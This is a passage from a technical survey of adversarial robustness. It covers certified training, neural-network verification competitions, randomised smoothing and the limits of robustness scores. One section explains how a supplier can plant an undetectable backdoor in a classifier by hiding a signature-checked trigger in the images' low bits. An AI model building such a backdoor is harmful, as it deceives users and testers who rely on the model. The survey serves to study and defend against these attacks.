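| Convex adversarial polytope, an earlier linear method | 2.23% | 8.56% |

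CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than intervals, but these networks had learned weights that suit intervals. A tester who used only CROWN would have certified 2.23% of the MNIST images for a network that is robust on at least 89.32% of them.

The methods also differ in speed. Interval bounds take about as long as running the network twice. For a network with L layers of n neurons, the full CROWN method takes roughly L × n times as long as one run. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and linear formulas only for the final bound, which reduces the factor to about the number of classes. That makes it fast enough to use at every step of training.

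### Training a network to be provable

Adversarial training and certified training approach the same worst-case loss from opposite sides. Adversarial training reduces the loss on examples that an attack has found, which is a lower bound on the worst case. Certified training reduces an upper bound computed by a method such as interval propagation. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that the first approach tends to produce accurate networks that are hard to certify, and the second produces networks that are easy to certify but less accurate. Most recent methods mix the two:

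training loss = α × (upper bound) + (1 − α) × (loss on adversarial examples)

Melis and colleagues replace the second term with one that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained network. They report the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks.

Raising certified accuracy usually lowers clean accuracy. In one CROWN-IBP comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, changing the weighting raised certified accuracy from 30.45% to 33.06% and lowered clean accuracy from 54.53% to 45.98%.

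Papers that report a single weighting can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several methods automatically and compared them over a range of trade-offs. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned, that no method was best in every case, and that recent gains were smaller than claimed, especially at larger budgets.

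### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that prove properties of neural networks. The organisers run every program themselves, on hardware of equal cost. A program scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

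That success rate of 94% is weak evidence about large image models, because many of the problems are small. Almost a third come from sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the budget for them is 1/255.

The largest network is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. It accounts for 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change. Its inclusion therefore doesn't mean that verifiers can certify ImageNet models at RobustBench's budget of 4/255.

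Verification often runs out of time even on moderate networks designed to be certifiable. Across the six networks in the group that includes the four CIFAR-10 ones above, α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts. Run one after another, these unresolved attempts would take about 35 days.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times, and an early program called Agate 955 times. Agate's count was partly due to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. If a program wrongly claims to have proved robustness, the organisers normally notice only if another program finds a counterexample.

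To catch more of these errors, the competition includes problems with known answers. One set consists of small networks made from logic puzzles, and half of these networks have a counterexample. Another contains planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, similar to the adversarial examples Zimmermann and colleagues planted to test attacks. In the long run, the organisers want every program to output a proof that a separate program can check.

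Rounding creates a subtler problem because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round every result. An image very close to the border between two classes may therefore get different answers on different machines. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the limits. Relaxing the limits changes the problem, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the altered input to stay exactly within the original limits. If the network's output for that input counts as wrong only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the program that found it still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result against a rival's proof.

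### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, as described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), builds a new classifier from an existing network without analysing that network. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise for each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

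Let p₁ be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change with an L2 size below R can alter the smoothed answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The formula works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the shift is small compared with σ. For any network, the first answer still has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) after a shift of size r. In the example, this lower limit is 0.91 at r = 0.5, so the runner-up can have at most 0.09. Both limits reach 0.5 at r = 1.16, where the guarantee ends.

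Nobody knows p₁ and p₂ exactly, so the tester estimates them by sampling and must allow for chance. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p₁ is at least about 0.976 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to 0.99. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 1.15. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. Even at 99.9% confidence for each image, a test of 10,000 images may produce up to about ten wrong certificates on average.

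The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may remain easy to fool. Getting the protection therefore requires deploying the smoothed version, which runs the network many times for each answer. The network also has to classify heavily noisy images accurately, which usually means training it on noisy images and accepting lower accuracy on clean ones.

In return, the method works for networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, on a network far too large for complete verification at that radius.

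The method is less useful for L∞ budgets. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 covers L∞ changes only up to about 5.3/255. With σ = 0.5, certifying 8/255 would require a p₁ of about 0.99975.

### Backdoors that no query test can find

A model's supplier may have deliberately hidden a backdoor in it, which makes the model behave normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a supplier can hide a backdoor so well that no practical test based on queries will reveal it.

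Their construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The supplier trains an ordinary classifier and adds a step that looks for a valid signature in the input. If the step finds one, the model gives a different answer. Otherwise, it runs the ordinary classifier. The lowest bit of each colour value is a convenient place to hide the signature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such bits, and changing them alters each value by at most 1/255. The key holder can therefore turn any image into an adversarial example well within the usual budget.

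A tester without the key gets the same answers from this model as from the honest one. Finding an input on which they differ would require forging a signature, which the proof assumes no efficient program can do. Banking and software updates rely on the same assumption. If one in 2¹²⁸ bit strings were a valid signature, a trillion random queries would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding one. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because the scores don't show whether a query is closer to a valid signature. Square Attack, a label-only attack and an agent limited to queries would all yield the honest model's robust accuracy, though this model's true robust accuracy could be zero.

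Someone who can read the code might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that stays hidden even from a tester with all the weights and training data. It works for simple models with a random first layer and a trained final one. The supplier draws the random weights from a secretly skewed distribution, and telling that distribution from the honest one is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The result doesn't extend to the deep networks on RobustBench.

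A valid certificate still rules out a trigger within the budget for the image it covers. But Goldwasser and colleagues' second result limits what efficient proofs can achieve. A sound verifier never certifies an image that has an adversarial example, so it must reject the backdoored model on every image. If it regularly certified the honest version, its outputs would distinguish the two models, which the assumption rules out. Any fast, sound verifier must therefore also fail on most honest models of that kind, however robust they are.

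Randomised smoothing avoids this obstacle by changing the model. Its certificate holds for any underlying network, including a backdoored one, as long as the user adds the noise and counts the network's answers. The noise also overwrites the low bits where the first construction hides its signature.

### Changes outside the budget

Attacks and proofs each cover only one set of changes to the input, and a real attacker need not stay within it. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, later expanded), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built eighteen new attacks that don't use the usual distance limits. These attacks add snow or wood grain, warp the picture or produce the blocky marks of JPEG compression, searching for the version of each effect that does the most harm. The tested defences had not been trained on these effects.

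Kaufmann and colleagues found that existing measures of robustness don't capture how well a model copes with such changes. Some other training strategies did better than standard adversarial training. A model's leaderboard rank under one budget is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to a different kind of change. These tests are also attacks, so they too can overestimate robustness, and another effect could expose a weakness that the eighteen tested missed.

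Proofs can cover changes other than pixel budgets if someone can describe those changes mathematically. One VNN-COMP problem set covers an indoor camera that moves or turns, but only by tiny amounts, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Another set concerns text. Its designers reword a sentence in several ways, turn each version into a list of numbers, and ask for a proof that covers the smallest box containing all of them. A new rewording may fall outside that box, where the proof doesn't apply.

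### Changes inside the budget that alter the picture

Conversely, some allowed changes may alter what the picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They then showed people some of the altered images that had fooled it, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels.

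If AutoAttack changes a blurry image of a cat so that people see a dog, the test counts the label "dog" as an error. A certificate has the same fault, since it requires the label to stay "cat". A score of 100% at this budget would then be a sign that the model's label stays the same despite changes that people notice.

The study was small, and its images came from attacks on one network. Attacks on robust networks may be especially likely to produce meaningful changes, because small meaningless ones no longer fool them. By the study's estimate, people still outperform the network by about 16 points, so invalid images explain only part of the network's errors. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted, from how robustness grows with model size and data, that it would level off near 90%. That agrees with the human result but doesn't confirm it, because the prediction extrapolates far beyond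 any network they trained.

### From a score to a deployment

A robustness score at one budget gives limited information about others. Every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so an accuracy certified at 8/255 is a lower bound on robust accuracy at 4/255. Similarly, accuracy under attack at 8/255 is an upper bound on robust accuracy at 16/255. Neither bound carries over in the other direction. Even less carries over when the distance measure changes. An L∞ certificate at 8/255 covers every L2 change up to 0.031, but the usual L2 budget is 0.5.

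The score is also an average over test images, while an attacker can choose which image to use. Suppose a model's robust accuracy is 75% and an attacker has ten suitable photographs of the same object. If the photographs fail independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one has an adversarial example. The average is more informative when the attacker can't choose the image.

When a network is in use, a certificate for a new image proves only that the network's answer is stable. The correct label isn't available to check the answer against, so a certified answer may be wrong. The share of new images that are both correctly classified and certified will match the test result only if the new images resemble the test images.

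Whether small changes matter depends on what else the attacker can do. Zhang and colleagues, who misled production image-and-text models with altered photographs, note that attackers often don't need to hide what they are doing and can get the same result with a sticker or an unusual picture. Limiting the attacker to small changes is realistic when a person sees the same image as the model and must not notice the change.

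Even then, the harm depends on how people use the answer. In one example, a model mistakes an altered picture of a headline about a dead billionaire for a photograph of Elon Musk. If a user asks who died, a model with access to the news finds no such report and rejects the story. But if the user asks only "who is it?", the model answers "Elon Musk", and readers who see that answer next to the headline may believe he is dead.
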